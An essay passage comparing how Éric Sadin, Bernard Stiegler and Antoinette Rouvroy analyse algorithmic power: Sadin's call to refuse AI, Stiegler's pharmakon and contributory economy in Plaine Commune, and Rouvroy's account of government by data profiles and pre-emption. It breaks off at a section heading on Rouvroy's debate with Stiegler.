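# Éric Sadin compared with Bernard Stiegler and Antoinette Rouvroy on algorithmic power

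## Éric Sadin's case for refusal

Éric Sadin, a French writer and philosopher, has published critical books on digital technology since 2009 and calls on people to keep automated systems out of areas of life such as work, school and law. Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020), also a French philosopher, wanted to rebuild the same technologies so that people could use them to produce and share knowledge. Antoinette Rouvroy, a Belgian philosopher of law, analyses how governing through data profiles bypasses the people governed. From the early 2010s on, all three argued in French that automated data processing had become a way of governing. Each uses different terms for it, but a convenient common name is algorithmic power, the capacity of automated data processing to steer what people do, know or decide.

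Sadin argues that software increasingly decides what counts as true, and that people have let this happen with very little debate. Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian, used the term "regime of truth" for the procedures and institutions by which a society decides what is true. A court applies one when it admits fingerprints as evidence but not dreams.

### How a result becomes an order

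Sadin reached the thesis in stages. Pizarro Contreras (2021), in *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin*, begins with *Surveillance globale* (2009), where Sadin described how databases, geolocation and biometrics are used to monitor everyone in order to prevent misconduct. In *La Société de l'anticipation* (2011), he wrote about machines that forecast behaviour and so remove chance and surprise from people's lives.

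By *L'Humanité augmentée* (2013), Sadin's concern had shifted from surveillance to automated decision-making. He wrote that people had surrendered their "decisional independence" to lines of code, and he foresaw a "robotized administration of life". The translations are from Thomas Sutherland's *Technocritique and its limits* (2025), one of the few studies of Sadin in English. In *La Vie algorithmique* (2015), Sadin called the new arrangement a regime of truth and gave it four axioms: systems gather information, analyse it in real time, detect significant correlations in it, and interpret phenomena automatically. Automated interpretation is the most important of these. Statisticians were finding correlations long before data centres existed, but a person used to decide what a correlation meant.

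In *La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016), Sadin adds a history of algorithmic power and blames Silicon Valley for it. He begins with San Francisco's counterculture of the 1960s and continues through the personal computer, the internet businesses of the 1990s, the data collection that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the smartphone. He argues that this history led to a doctrine in which human beings are deficient by nature and software is sold as the repair. Politicians in other countries then tried to create their own Silicon Valleys.

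Sadin's case centres on what he calls alethic power, an idea from *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* (2018). The term comes from the Greek *alētheia*, truth or unveiling, and refers to the authority people give to systems that state how things are and what should therefore be done. A system evaluates a situation faster than a person could, and people accept the result as true. Because the result already implies an action to be taken at once, no one has time to weigh the matter, ask a colleague or do something else. Such systems, in Sutherland's translation, end up "delegitimizing the specific time of human examination".

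In an interview with the Argentine newspaper *Página/12*, republished in Portuguese by the Brazilian institute IHU (2020), Sadin compared artificial intelligence to religion. Religion presents dogmas that believers are expected to obey, and AI presents its findings with such apparent expertise that users obey too. His example is the navigation app Waze. Drivers believe the app because it has surveyed the traffic, and they take the turn two hundred metres ahead without discussing the route.

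Sadin ranks these systems by how much pressure they put on people. Waze and the smart speaker only encourage certain choices, as does a L'Oréal mirror that analyses the user's face and recommends a cream or a rest in the mountains. He places software that interviews and selects job candidates at an imperative stage, along with programs that set insurance premiums or grant loans. He calls the last stage coercive and finds it in Amazon's warehouses, where workers take their orders from signals instead of a boss and become, he says, robots of flesh and bone.

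The scale is useful, but it stretches the concept of alethic power. A driver follows Waze because she believes it, whereas a warehouse worker follows the signal because his employer can dismiss him, and he would follow it even if he thought it was stupid. Alethic power explains the driver's behavior much better than the worker's, because the employer is using a new tool to exercise an old kind of power.

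Sadin's case is strongest when the systems work. Suppose Waze always finds the fastest road, and hiring software always picks the candidate who scores highest on the employer's criteria. Users then have less reason to check the results. They also stop asking whether speed or obedience was the right goal, because someone else, usually a company with something to sell, has already chosen it. Sadin (2018) complained in a newspaper article that human beings must now submit to the equations of their own artefacts, mainly to serve private interests. The systems also improve with use. Pizarro Contreras describes a companion notion, "kairos power" (from the Greek for the right moment), as software's capacity to respond instantly and correct itself after each reaction, until users can notice hardly any misfit.

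Sadin compares the arrangement to the Leviathan of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, whose subjects give up private violence in return for safety. Under what Sadin calls the algorithmic Leviathan, people give up their monopoly on reasoning for ends that are only "profitable and utilitarian". Disagreement has no obvious place in such an order, since people who accept a result as correct see nothing left to debate. D'Addario (2020) quotes a typically emphatic version from the 2018 book, in which Sadin says the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama was wrong to see the end of history in the fall of the Berlin Wall, because it is happening now, through AI.

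### The debt to Ellul, and the human being worth defending

Sadin openly draws much of this from Jacques Ellul, the French sociologist and Protestant thinker. The title of his 2018 book echoes Ellul's *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954). Ellul used *la technique* to mean not just machines but a logic that grows by itself, puts means ahead of ends and pushes out whatever cannot be calculated. In *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, the Spanish edition of *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025), Sadin (2026) quotes Ellul on the modern search for the most efficient method in every activity. Ellul also anticipated Sadin's argument about truth when he wrote in *The Technological System* (1977) that the computer's encoded picture of the world was coming to seem truer to people than the reality they lived in.

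Scholars disagree about how much Sadin adds to Ellul. Sutherland finds his basic framework "strikingly similar" to Ellul's. Pizarro Contreras sees a break, because Ellul held that technique is autonomous, independent of economics and politics, whereas Sadin ties it to liberalism and to a human wish to be rid of discomfort. The history in *La Silicolonisation du monde* supports Pizarro Contreras's reading, since it is full of firms, universities and ministers who could have acted otherwise. Refusal also depends on people having such choices, such as whether a school signs a contract, because nobody can refuse a force that runs by itself.

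Sadin wants to protect an idea of the human being that he takes from the European Enlightenment. Autonomy, for him, means judging and choosing for oneself and answering for the choice. Finitude means the limits that come with being a person: hesitation, doubt, partial knowledge and mistakes. Silicon Valley treats these limits as faults, so software that removes doubt seems to do people a service. Sadin thinks freedom depends on them. In his view, doubt is the state in which someone actually chooses, so software that removes it takes the choice away. *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, Sébastien Navarro's January 2026 review in A contretemps, quotes a passage from the 2018 book in which Sadin attributes the appeal of AI to the anguish of having to decide without certainty, with error possible at every moment.

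Sadin frames the claim as a "natural right to use our subjectivity". In *La Vie algorithmique* he prefers the word "ethics" to "morality" because, he argues, moral codes vary with religion and tradition, while ethics protects what every human being needs to live well. Three tasks follow from this: to defend values such as privacy, individual freedom and the rule against using people as instruments; to provide good conditions for individual and collective fulfilment; and to keep public space and common goods out of private hands. Few people would object to any of these tasks, which is a strength but also a weakness, because a teacher or a judge could not work out from the list alone which system to refuse.

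### Who refuses what

Sadin makes clearer which AI systems he wants people to refuse in an article that Green Left published in English ahead of the Paris AI summit of February 2025. He complains that the phrase "artificial intelligence" lumps together different things. He does not object to software that helps the aviation industry save fuel, which leaves people in charge. He objects to systems that interpret situations and recommend the response, above all at work, and to generative systems that produce sentences, images and sounds. He drew a similar distinction in his IHU interview, saying that factory automation in the 1970s at least took over dangerous and unhealthy jobs.

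Sadin argues that individuals can refuse AI tools by not using them. The headline of Perfil's *Éric Sadin* (2026), a long interview with the Argentine newspaper, quotes him as saying that nobody can be anti-capitalist, or give up flying, and then use ChatGPT or Claude. He also wants professions to refuse together, and in the Green Left article he asks each sector to draft a charter of minimum demands, nationally and internationally. He sharply criticises artists' organisations that ask AI companies for royalties, on the grounds that demanding payment accepts that machines should take over the work.

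Sadin distrusts utopias for a practical reason. In 2018 he argued that the technology industry has one of its own and has won the battle of ideas, so building a rival utopia would not stop anything. He recommends instead "a multitude of concrete, sustained, and cumulative acts" in the places where the abuses happen. He thinks most lawmakers are starry-eyed about innovation and worn down by lobbyists, and a chapter of *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* is titled "The great illusion of regulation". This fits awkwardly with the book's introduction, which reproaches political leaders for never having called for an outright ban on generative AI, since only lawmakers can pass a ban.

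The programme had a public trial on 10 February 2025, when a counter-summit met at the Théâtre de la Concorde, a few hundred metres from the Grand Palais, where heads of state and technology executives were attending the AI Action Summit. Nineteen organisations of translators, illustrators, screenwriters, composers and others signed a statement of support, Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025), which names Sadin as the event's designer and the National Union of Journalists (SNJ) as co-organiser. It lists seven themes: environment, education, public services, writing, information, image and voice. The press report in QdA also names Sadin and Éric Barbier, the SNJ's specialist on generative AI, as the organisers, but describes a two-day meeting.

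Sadin wanted testimony from people who already worked with these systems, and the coverage suggests that he got it. VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) reports that a union representative from France Travail, the public employment service, said generative AI now answered unemployed people's emails in place of staff. A postal workers' representative described a conversational robot at La Banque Postale that handles some 300,000 calls a month. But some speakers did not call for refusal. Stéphanie de Vanssay, of the teachers' union UNSA, said that students were using AI "whether we like it or not" and that schools urgently needed to explain how and why to use it. The counter-summit showed that Sadin could bring union representatives together, but it is weaker evidence that organised labour shares his remedy.

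### After ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Sadin told Perfil that he slept badly that night. Until then he had written mainly about systems that judge and prescribe. *La Vie spectrale* (2023) covered generative AI together with the metaverse, and *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* is entirely about generative AI. Sadin argues that machines first relieved people of physical effort, which denied nothing essential in them, and later of cognitive tasks. Now, he says, people hand over the faculties with which they think, write and imagine. He still holds that systems have alethic power, meaning that their output is taken as a truth that prescribes how to act, but they now also supply the words a person might have used to answer back.

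Sadin opens the book with a fable about nightingales, who learn to sing by listening to their elders, practising and competing. A few of them announce a device that will produce songs on request. Nearly all the birds stop practising and rush to use it, pleased to save time for other activities, though nobody can name any. They lose the learning, the rivalry and the pleasure of singing, however well the device sings.

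In interviews, Sadin applies the fable to schools and work. He told Libération (2025) that large numbers of pupils had given up writing, an activity that helps to form thought, and that teachers no longer understood what they were for. Fernández Irusta (2026), in *Éric Sadin*, reports that while in Buenos Aires, Sadin scolded adults who abandon their children to generative AI. He expects automation to destroy service jobs that nothing will replace. He counters the general enthusiasm with Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, by which he means careful judgement when facing something potentially dangerous.

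Sadin also draws on a theory of language, which supports his case less well. He told Libération that language models pick the word that has most often followed the previous one, so they tend to repeat what people have already said. He contrasts them with human beings, who associate ideas freely and do not know what they are about to say. He calls the machine's product "thanatologos", a language of death. His account describes current models poorly, since they use the whole preceding text and readily produce sentences and arguments that nobody has written before. The case for refusal does not need this theory, because a machine that wrote with complete originality would give pupils an even better reason to stop writing.

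A deeper change concerns the role of consent. In 2018 Sadin stressed that algorithmic systems had received the power to decide without people's agreement. In 2025 he puts much of the blame on people themselves. He argues that since the Industrial Revolution most people have put up with using their own abilities less and less, at first to survive and later in return for comfort, and that the rush to ChatGPT completes this exchange. He adds that the process is irreversible, except at the margins and through the fierce will of some individuals or groups. In the 2018 book, by contrast, he was confident that every movement contemptuous of freedom eventually meets resistance. Navarro, in A contretemps, suspects that Sadin no longer quite believes in the demands he makes at the end of the new book.

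Sadin may also declare too many turning points. He used the phrase "anthropological rupture" in the subtitle of his 2011 book, and in 2020 he said that technology had acquired the power to command for the first time in its history. Sutherland objects that "never before" recurs so often in the books that it becomes hard to tell what is distinctive about the present. The objection is fair, but taking directions from a machine still differs from letting it write one's letters, regardless of when each began.

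### Sutherland's objection

Sutherland accepts much of Sadin's diagnosis, thinks events largely bear out his pessimism, and admires his insistence on concrete acts. But he rejects Sadin's assumption that everyone naturally possesses a complete autonomy that technology has damaged. Sutherland argues that nobody has ever had such autonomy, so any tool, law or institution can count as an obstacle to it, and no refusal will restore it. And if the system is as total as Sadin maintains, nobody can tell a free act from one the system permits. Sutherland concludes that this reduces refusal to asceticism, an endless effort to purify oneself of technology.

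People acquire judgement through schooling, books, arguments and method, all of which are techniques in a broad sense. If Sadin calls judgement innate, he hides the work that produces it. Anyone who defends thinking on the grounds that it is naturally beyond automation also has no argument left once a machine does it. Sutherland thinks the useful question is why people should keep certain activities for themselves even when they could automate them.

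In 2009 Sadin mocked the "naivety" of writers, among them Plato, Rousseau and Heidegger, who imagine a human core that history has corrupted and people must recover. Sutherland, who reports the passage in a note, replies that Sadin's later books make the same appeal. Many of their sentences do, but the books also contain a better answer to this objection than their rhetoric suggests. In *L'Humanité augmentée*, according to Pizarro Contreras, Sadin treats humans and their techniques as historically interdependent and asks for a conscious position towards these systems instead of their destruction. Sadin also writes that the nightingale's gift for song is "not at all innate"; the birds acquire it because older ones sing and younger ones practise.

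On that reading, refusal keeps a practice going while there are still people who can teach it, but restores nothing. This fits Sadin's belief that lost abilities do not return and his advice to act before a new system is established. It also provides the test that Sutherland found missing. A school that has pupils write their own essays has succeeded if they learn to write, whether or not they become sovereign individuals, and it may use any number of other techniques to teach them. Sadin never develops this reading himself, and a few pages after the fable he writes again about "our innate gifts".

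The repair does not resolve a problem that Pizarro Contreras noticed in 2021, which is that Sadin had not reconciled human autonomy with the equally human passion for comfort. The fable makes this problem worse. Its moral is that nightingales, and probably all living things, will always prefer a cosy corner of the nest to the tiring use of their abilities. If so, laziness is at least as natural as song, and an appeal to nature gives no reason to choose song. Sadin would need to show that writing, judging and deciding together are worth the effort even to people who would be content without them.

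## Bernard Stiegler: rebuilding technology instead of rejecting it

Sutherland objected that people owe their judgement to schooling, books and method, so Sadin has no natural autonomy to defend. Bernard Stiegler started from that premise. He held that human beings have never existed apart from their techniques, and he asked which techniques help them think and decide. His own education was an example. He went to prison in the late 1970s for armed robbery, and in Ballast's *Bernard Stiegler : « Le capitalisme conduit à une automatisation généralisée »* (2019) he recalls learning philosophy in his cell, with no limit on his work except the need to sleep. He later founded and directed the Institut de recherche et d'innovation (IRI), a research institute at the Centre Pompidou in Paris.

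### Remedy and poison

Stiegler's central concept is the pharmakon, a Greek word for both remedy and poison. It comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth invents writing and offers it to the Egyptian king Thamous as a remedy for forgetting, since written records outlive people and hold more than anyone can remember. Thamous answers that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and will repeat things they have never understood. Anne Alombert, a French philosopher who works with Stiegler's ideas, adds in *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025) that Plato also feared a political danger from the sophists, who learned written speeches by heart and sold them whether or not they were true.

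Plato hoped that living conversation could escape these defects. Jacques Derrida, who taught Stiegler, argued in "Plato's Pharmacy" (1972) that it could not, and that nobody can settle whether writing is a remedy or a poison. Stiegler accepted the argument but found it incomplete. In an interview with Heidenreich and Weber-Stein, published in *Bernard Stiegler* (2024), he objects that Derrida offers nothing positive about the pharmakon, when the decisive question is how to turn a poison into a remedy.

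Stiegler used "tool" for an object and "pharmakon" for a relationship that changes the person in it. A mason who has worked with the same hammer for years has a different body and mind because of it. This is a stronger claim than the commonplace that a knife may cut bread or people.

Memory is the most important example. The philosopher Edmund Husserl distinguished primary retention, which keeps the start of a sentence in mind while one hears the end, from secondary retention, the store of past experience that makes two listeners hear the same talk differently. Stiegler added tertiary retention, which is memory kept outside the body, on paper, on a disk or in sand. Thales could check a geometrical argument step by step because he had written the steps down. On this account, writing made that kind of reasoning possible.

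It follows that no human being is untouched by technology. Even a pupil who writes an essay by hand is using a technique, writing, that has reshaped human thought. Stiegler thought that people could not be fully autonomous but could take care of what they depend on. He called the skilled way of depending on something adoption and the passive way adaptation. A patient who takes morphine briefly, at the right dose, has adopted it, while one who merely adapts to it may become addicted.

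### How the system uses up knowledge

Stiegler's diagnosis begins with grammatisation, his word for breaking a continuous flow, such as speech or behaviour, into separate units that can be recorded, laid out and calculated. The alphabet did this to speech, and databases now do it to purchases, journeys and friendships. In an October 2014 debate with Rouvroy, published as *Le régime de vérité numérique* (2015), he treated government by data profiles as the latest stage of this process.

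Once a machine holds the units, it can take over the skill that produced them. Stiegler called the result proletarianisation, the loss of knowledge and skill to machines. He took the idea from Marx's account of factory workers, though he thought Socrates had already described it. He applied it well beyond factories, and because his definition does not require poverty, even a banker can be a proletarian. In the Ballast interview he mentions people who no longer remember telephone numbers, writers who let software finish their sentences, and senior managers who do not understand the systems they run.

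Stiegler also mentions taxi drivers who follow GPS, which is similar to Sadin's example of Waze. Sadin worries that drivers let the app decide, while Stiegler worries that they no longer know the city well enough to overrule it. Stiegler's version has the advantage that someone could test it by asking drivers to find their way without the app.

Once a company has moved the driver's knowledge into software, it can eventually replace the driver with automation. Stiegler expected this to happen quickly and to undermine the economy, because people without wages cannot buy what the robots make. In 2014 he attributed to Bill Gates a proposal to lower wages until workers could compete with robots, and dismissed it, arguing that lower wages would reduce demand even further.

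Stiegler described the whole process as entropic. In physics, entropy is roughly disorder, but he used the word for the loss of diversity and of the capacity to produce anything new. He argued that a system that lives off human knowledge while destroying it must destroy itself. In the 2014 debate he cited Frédéric Kaplan's analysis of Google, which profits from language but also standardises it, reducing the variety it exploits. IRI's *Rapport d’activités 2025* (2025) gives a newer example, a 2024 *Nature* article showing that language models degenerate into gibberish when trained repeatedly on machine-generated text.

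Stiegler was too confident here. The *Nature* result concerns indiscriminate training on model-generated text, and developers can select that text, check it and mix it with other data. Models have kept improving while the web has filled with their output. An economy could also leave people less capable and stay profitable for a long time, which is closer to what Sadin fears. Stiegler's claim that people lose skills is much better supported than his claim that this loss will make the system collapse.

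### De-automation and the contributory economy

Stiegler's first remedy was de-automation, which means reopening automated processes to human interpretation, debate and decision. He explained it with Immanuel Kant's distinction between understanding, which analyses data according to rules, and reason, which decides what to aim for. Machines can take over understanding. In 2008 the journalist Chris Anderson claimed that, with enough data, correlations make theories unnecessary. Stiegler thought this meant keeping understanding and throwing away reason.

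De-automation can therefore leave the machine running. IRI's 2025 report compares it to an actor who learns a part until it becomes automatic in order to be free to improvise. A bank that rebuilt its loan software this way might keep the calculations but show the applicant and the clerk how the program had assessed the file, and let them dispute that assessment before anyone decided. Stiegler wanted similar tools for scholars and citizens to record competing interpretations and work through them together.

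People need time to do this, and Stiegler hoped automation would give it to them. He spoke of an *otium* for the people, after the Latin word for the leisure in which nobles were free to think. When Ballast's interviewer suggested that handing minor tasks to machines frees the brain for better things, Stiegler agreed, provided that new institutions taught people how to use the machines and the time. Without them, he said, the pharmakon inevitably becomes a poison.

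Stiegler's contributory economy would pay people for building and sharing knowledge as automation reduces employment. The model is the French scheme for performing-arts workers, the *intermittents du spectacle*, who can draw unemployment benefit between engagements if they have worked enough hours. An actor, for example, can use that time to rehearse or learn. In *Les Territoires apprenants contributifs* (Visions solidaires pour demain), Stiegler proposes extending this status to trades such as building, cooking and car repair. People without qualifications, single mothers and the unemployed would receive a contributory income if they committed to acquiring knowledge and passing it on. Under IRI's design, they could renew it by using that knowledge in intermittent jobs.

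The condition distinguishes the scheme from a basic income and creates its main difficulty, since somebody has to judge what counts as knowledge. But it does give a practical answer to the problem Sadin illustrates with nightingales that prefer a cosy nest to singing practice, because people with the same preference might still practise if they were paid.

### Plaine Commune

Stiegler tried to build such an economy in Plaine Commune, a group of nine municipalities north of Paris with about 430,000 inhabitants. According to IRI's *Rapport d’activités 2016* (2017), Emmanuel Macron and two other ministers asked Plaine Commune's president, Patrick Braouezec, on 5 May 2016 to set up a pilot with IRI and a local research centre. Stiegler and Braouezec presented the plan that September at the Fête de l'Humanité, a left-wing festival. Ferreira's *For a “disruption, European style”* (2016) reported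 that the project would be based on open source and contributory income. Work began in 2017, and IRI's *Appel à candidatures doctorales transdisciplinaires* (2017) offered funded doctorates in every discipline.

The guiding idea was that nobody knows how to deal with automation or smartphones, so everyone has to do research. The first project, the "contributory clinic", dealt with small children and screens. Marie-Claude Bossière, a child psychiatrist, had noticed that more and more toddlers in Saint-Denis were receiving autism diagnoses that she thought were mistaken. Exhausted mothers, often alone, were using smartphones to keep their children quiet. Researchers held a seminar on infants and devices, then took the material, including difficult texts, to a public mother-and-child health centre, where nurses and parents discussed it and compared it with their own experience.

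About two and a half years in, Stiegler said the programme involved only a few dozen people and had an annual budget of €700,000. He had asked for ten years to produce results. The contributory income still required an act of parliament.

According to IRI's 2025 report, a training course that grew out of the clinic took 55 childcare and health professionals and 34 parents through nine sessions each between 2022 and 2025. Beforehand, 65 per cent of the health professionals and 80 per cent of the families said they did not know enough to deal with screens. Afterwards, 90 per cent of all participants said they were sufficiently equipped, and some reported less screen time at home. Parents from the course now run an association that holds its own workshops.

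These figures are encouraging, but they come from the organisers and rest on what 89 people said about themselves. IRI reports no comparison group. In a better test, now in preparation, local doctors and a hospital plan to follow 290 families with children under three.

The economic half of the programme has produced much less. IRI made its first payments in a local currency, the ECO, in 2025, notably for cooking workshops. The project then stopped because money from the 2024 Olympics ran out. The 2025 report still describes the contributory income as something parents should receive under a future experimental law. After nearly ten years, Plaine Commune offers some evidence that Stiegler's method of shared research can work in small groups, but almost none about whether his economy would work.

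### Can the technology be turned?

Sadin and Stiegler both think people are losing abilities they need, and both blame the business model of Silicon Valley. They disagree about what to do with the technology. In 2014 Stiegler said that he and his colleagues did not believe at all that banning big data was possible. He added that the technologies behind algorithmic power were not what people should reject, because producing collective intelligence depended on them.

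Sadin and Stiegler do not seem to have debated each other in print, so this contrast comes from their separate writings. In its 2025 report, Stiegler's institute asks whether to carry on from Sadin's counter-summit or look for ways to combine AI with human contributions, and it devotes most of the report to the second option.

Stiegler's first claim, that bans are impossible, is too sweeping. Since July 2025 France has banned childcare centres from exposing children under three to any screen, and IRI welcomes the rule as a vindication of its clinic. His second claim is harder to dismiss. Millions of strangers could not have written Wikipedia together on paper, and anyone who rejects networked computing altogether also gives up that kind of collaboration.

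Sadin's best answer concerns generative AI, which had not reached its present form when Stiegler died in 2020. A pupil who has a chatbot write an essay gets no practice in writing, whether a corporation or a cooperative owns the chatbot and whether or not its code is open. Sadin can also argue that rebuilding technology one neighbourhood at a time can hardly keep up with the pace of change. Stiegler, who sat for three years on France's National Digital Council, complained that ministers' questions were out of date within three or four months.

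Stiegler's side can reply to the point about pace that pupils already use the commercial product, and a school that merely keeps it out of the classroom teaches them nothing about it. Sadin is right about the essay itself, because changing a system's owner does not help when the system does exactly what a learner needs to practise.

### Alombert on generative AI

Alombert concedes much of this. She argues in her 2025 article that writing moved memory outside the body, whereas ChatGPT moves expression outside it, and expression exercises memory and imagination together. In *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), she goes further and calls the industrial and economic model of today's generative AI intrinsically toxic. But she thinks people can build algorithms that work differently. Tournesol, for example, recommends videos based on users' ratings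 of their reliability and importance. She and her colleagues have also built a tool that transcribes online videos so that researchers can search for a word and go straight to the moment when someone says it, but leaves the writing to them.

Her proposals are more specific than Stiegler's:

- Chatbots should not say "I", because the pronoun suggests a self and encourages attachment. European law already restricts deceptive interfaces, and she would extend the rule to cover this.
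- Large AI companies should pay into a democratically managed fund for good content and contributory platforms, an idea she developed with the economist Gaël Giraud.
- Social networks should have to admit recommendation algorithms made by others. She calls this algorithmic pluralism, and a parliamentary inquiry into TikTok has endorsed it.
- Developers should build small, specialised models that run locally and automate only tasks that people have collectively agreed to automate.

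Alombert also wants pupils to learn to write with a pencil before they write prompts, which Sadin could fully agree with. He would probably reject the fund, since a collective payment seems open to the same objection as the royalties artists' organisations have asked for. Alombert could answer that the companies have already taken the material, and that the money would support alternatives to those companies.

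One of her arguments is weaker now that language models prove new theorems. She holds that these models eliminate anything singular or new because they calculate what is probable, and she gives a new mathematical theorem as an example of the novelty that culture needs. Her proposals still hold, since a chatbot can foster dependence even if it is original.

### Accommodation and imprecision

Stiegler's idea that every technology is a pharmakon, both poison and remedy, can easily become an excuse. A minister can agree with it, promise to develop the remedy and still sign the vendor's contract. Stiegler made this easier by telling Heidenreich and Weber-Stein that no pharmakon is bad in itself, not even the atomic bomb. When they asked whether heroin and caffeine didn't differ as substances, he replied that effects depend on circumstances.

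But he did include refusal among the possible prescriptions. He said that someone who knows a pharmakon well may conclude that it is very dangerous and nobody should use it. Alombert rules out the excuse more firmly by insisting that the pharmakon concerns what a technology is built to do, as well as how people use it. A school that buys a commercial chatbot and teaches "responsible use" has therefore not done what she asks. Neither of them gives a rule for deciding when a design is beyond repair. Stiegler said that such questions must be judged case by case, which leaves a teacher about as uncertain as Sadin's list of values does.

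Other critics object to how Stiegler argued, especially late in life. The artist Grégory Chatonsky, in *Les deux pharmakon*, suspects him of betraying Derrida, for whom the meaning of *pharmakon* stayed undecidable. Moore, in *Crediting Stiegler*, reports the charge that Stiegler became less rigorous as he wrote more about social collapse, and that he attacked capitalism's pursuit of certainty while being dogmatically certain himself. Moore thinks part of this inconsistency is only apparent.

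Stiegler makes factual errors in the Ballast interview that the critics can use. He attributes to MIT the estimate that 47 per cent of American jobs could be automated, but it came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford. He also says that Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, told a Senate committee in 2008 that nobody understood the economic system any more. Greenspan was addressing a House committee, and he admitted a flaw in his own view of how markets work.

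These slips do little damage to the theory, but his exaggerations do more. In the same interview he says that people can no longer write, count, raise their children or bury their parents, and that they no longer know how to do anything. Yet he described the street mechanics of Saint-Denis as something like magicians and admired mothers there who cook for an entire apartment block, and his programme depended on what such people knew.

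## Antoinette Rouvroy: government by data profiles

Antoinette Rouvroy, who works at the University of Namur, studies a way of governing people without asking them anything, whereas Stiegler's programme depended on asking people what they knew. In the interview *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde* (2016), she recalls first studying what employers and insurers might do with genetic tests that predict disease. She then turned to predictions based on digital data, which companies and governments can make about almost anyone.

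Rouvroy developed her main concept, algorithmic governmentality, with the philosopher Thomas Berns. "Governmentality" is Foucault's word for the reasoning and methods that authorities use to steer people's conduct. In *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, Rouvroy and Berns (2013) define the algorithmic form as a rationality that relies on the automated collection, aggregation and analysis of massive amounts of data to model, anticipate and influence possible behaviour in advance. Their definition covers airlines and banks as well as states.

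### From traces to profiles

Rouvroy and Berns divide the process into three stages, which in practice run together. The first is automated collection, in which shops, public agencies, websites and phones record purchases, journeys and messages by default, often before anyone knows what the records will be useful for. People mostly leave these traces without choosing to provide them. A single trace reveals so little that few people mind, and it looks objective because nobody produced it to make an impression.

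In the next stage, data mining, software searches the records for correlations. The hypotheses come from the data, whereas traditional statisticians started with a hypothesis and tested it. The results therefore seem to come straight from reality, without human judgement. Rouvroy and Berns don't object to correlations as long as people remember that a correlation is not a cause and that acting on one can help make it true. In Rouvroy's example of hiring, if men hold most of the well-paid jobs, software that learns from those records will rate men as better candidates, and an employer who follows it will keep hiring men.

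In the last stage, a company or agency matches someone to a profile and acts on the prediction. Rouvroy and Berns describe a traveller who looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa and finds a fare of €180. She checks other sites and returns half an hour later, when the fare is €230. The airline's software has classed her as a "captive traveller", who needs the ticket and will pay more, and has raised the fare to alarm her into buying. On another computer the fare is still €180. Rouvroy and Berns don't name the airline or document the case, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove that airlines used it.

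This form of government uses fragments of data, such as a click or a departure date, which mean almost nothing by themselves, and profiles, which are patterns drawn from data on thousands of other people. It does not involve asking the traveller why she is going to Pisa. Rouvroy and Berns conclude that the trouble with such a "statistical double" is less that it exposes people's secrets than that they have no relationship with it. They cannot recognise themselves in it or argue with it, yet companies can act on them using it alone.

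Supporters reply that profiling is fairer than human judgement because software can ignore class, religion and ethnicity. Rouvroy and Berns take this appeal seriously, because profiling seems to treat the businessman and the cleaner, the Sikh and the Icelander, alike. But Rouvroy points out that a lender can score applicants by the default rate among people who live in similar neighbourhoods, shop at the same kind of store or visit the same forums. A woman whom a bank rejects because of her sex can sue, and other women may join her. The customers of a discount supermarket have no such history of fighting together, and they are unlikely to learn that shopping there counted against them.

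### Pre-emption

Rouvroy uses the term "pre-emption" for the characteristic method of this kind of government, and she distinguishes it from prevention and legal prohibition. For example, a legislature can prohibit fare-dodging on a railway and fine offenders. A transport authority can try to prevent it by dealing with a cause, for instance by making tickets cheaper for people who cannot afford them. The railway could pre-empt it by installing gates that stay shut for anyone whose profile resembles a fare-dodger's. It would not need to know why people dodge fares or wait for anyone to do so.

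In the lecture published with her 2014 debate with Stiegler, Rouvroy concedes that pre-emption may be more effective than law. But she worries that preventing an offence also removes the chance to contest the law. Someone who breaks a law can tell a court that it is unjust or does not fit the case, and judges then have to interpret it. A passenger in front of a closed gate has done nothing, and so has no act to defend and no trial in which to challenge the rule. Mistakes do not necessarily discredit the system either. Rouvroy and Berns observe that agencies looking for terrorists or fraudsters want to avoid missing any, so they do not count the innocent people they stop as failures.

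Rouvroy goes too far when she says that the possibility of disobedience disappears completely. The traveller to Pisa gets the old fare back by changing computers, which is a small act of disobedience. But the traveller has to suspect that a profile exists before she can evade it, so pre-emption does most harm to people who never find out they have been profiled.

### The insurer and the victim

In Rouvroy's best example, which is hypothetical, a life insurer searches social networks and mailing lists for applicants who suffer domestic violence. Victims are easy to find because they go to online forums for advice and support. The insurer believes it is unfair to make low-risk customers pay for others, so it matches each premium as closely as possible to the individual's risk. A woman whose partner beats her is more likely to die early, so by this logic her premium should rise. But the insurer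 goes further and drops her, treating her as if she were almost dead already.

Even if the insurer has its odds exactly right, Rouvroy objects that domestic violence is a misfortune whose cost society should share. She also objects that the insurer makes the woman suffer now for something that may never happen, since she might leave her partner or the police might arrest him. Rouvroy and Berns add that perfectly individual pricing destroys the idea of insurance, which exists because people pool risks.

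Insurers were already doing this before big data. A 1994 survey by US congressional staff found that eight of the sixteen largest insurers considered domestic violence when deciding whom to cover or how much to charge, and many states later restricted the practice. The insurer Rouvroy describes, by contrast, needs no medical file or police report and can use a victim's request for help against her without her knowing.

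Neither Sadin nor Stiegler discusses this case, so their answers have to be inferred. Sadin would ask insurers, and the actuaries and doctors who work for them, to refuse to use automated profiling in decisions about cover. Asking the woman herself to refuse would make little sense, because she would have to leave the forum and lose the support she went there for. Stiegler's de-automation would let her dispute the inference before anyone decided. But if the debate were only about its accuracy, she would still lose her cover, so people would also have to ask whether insurers should price this risk at all. If only one insurer ignored the data, it might lose low-risk customers to cheaper rivals. Both remedies would therefore probably need the backing of law, which is also where Rouvroy looks for a remedy.

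### The debate with Stiegler

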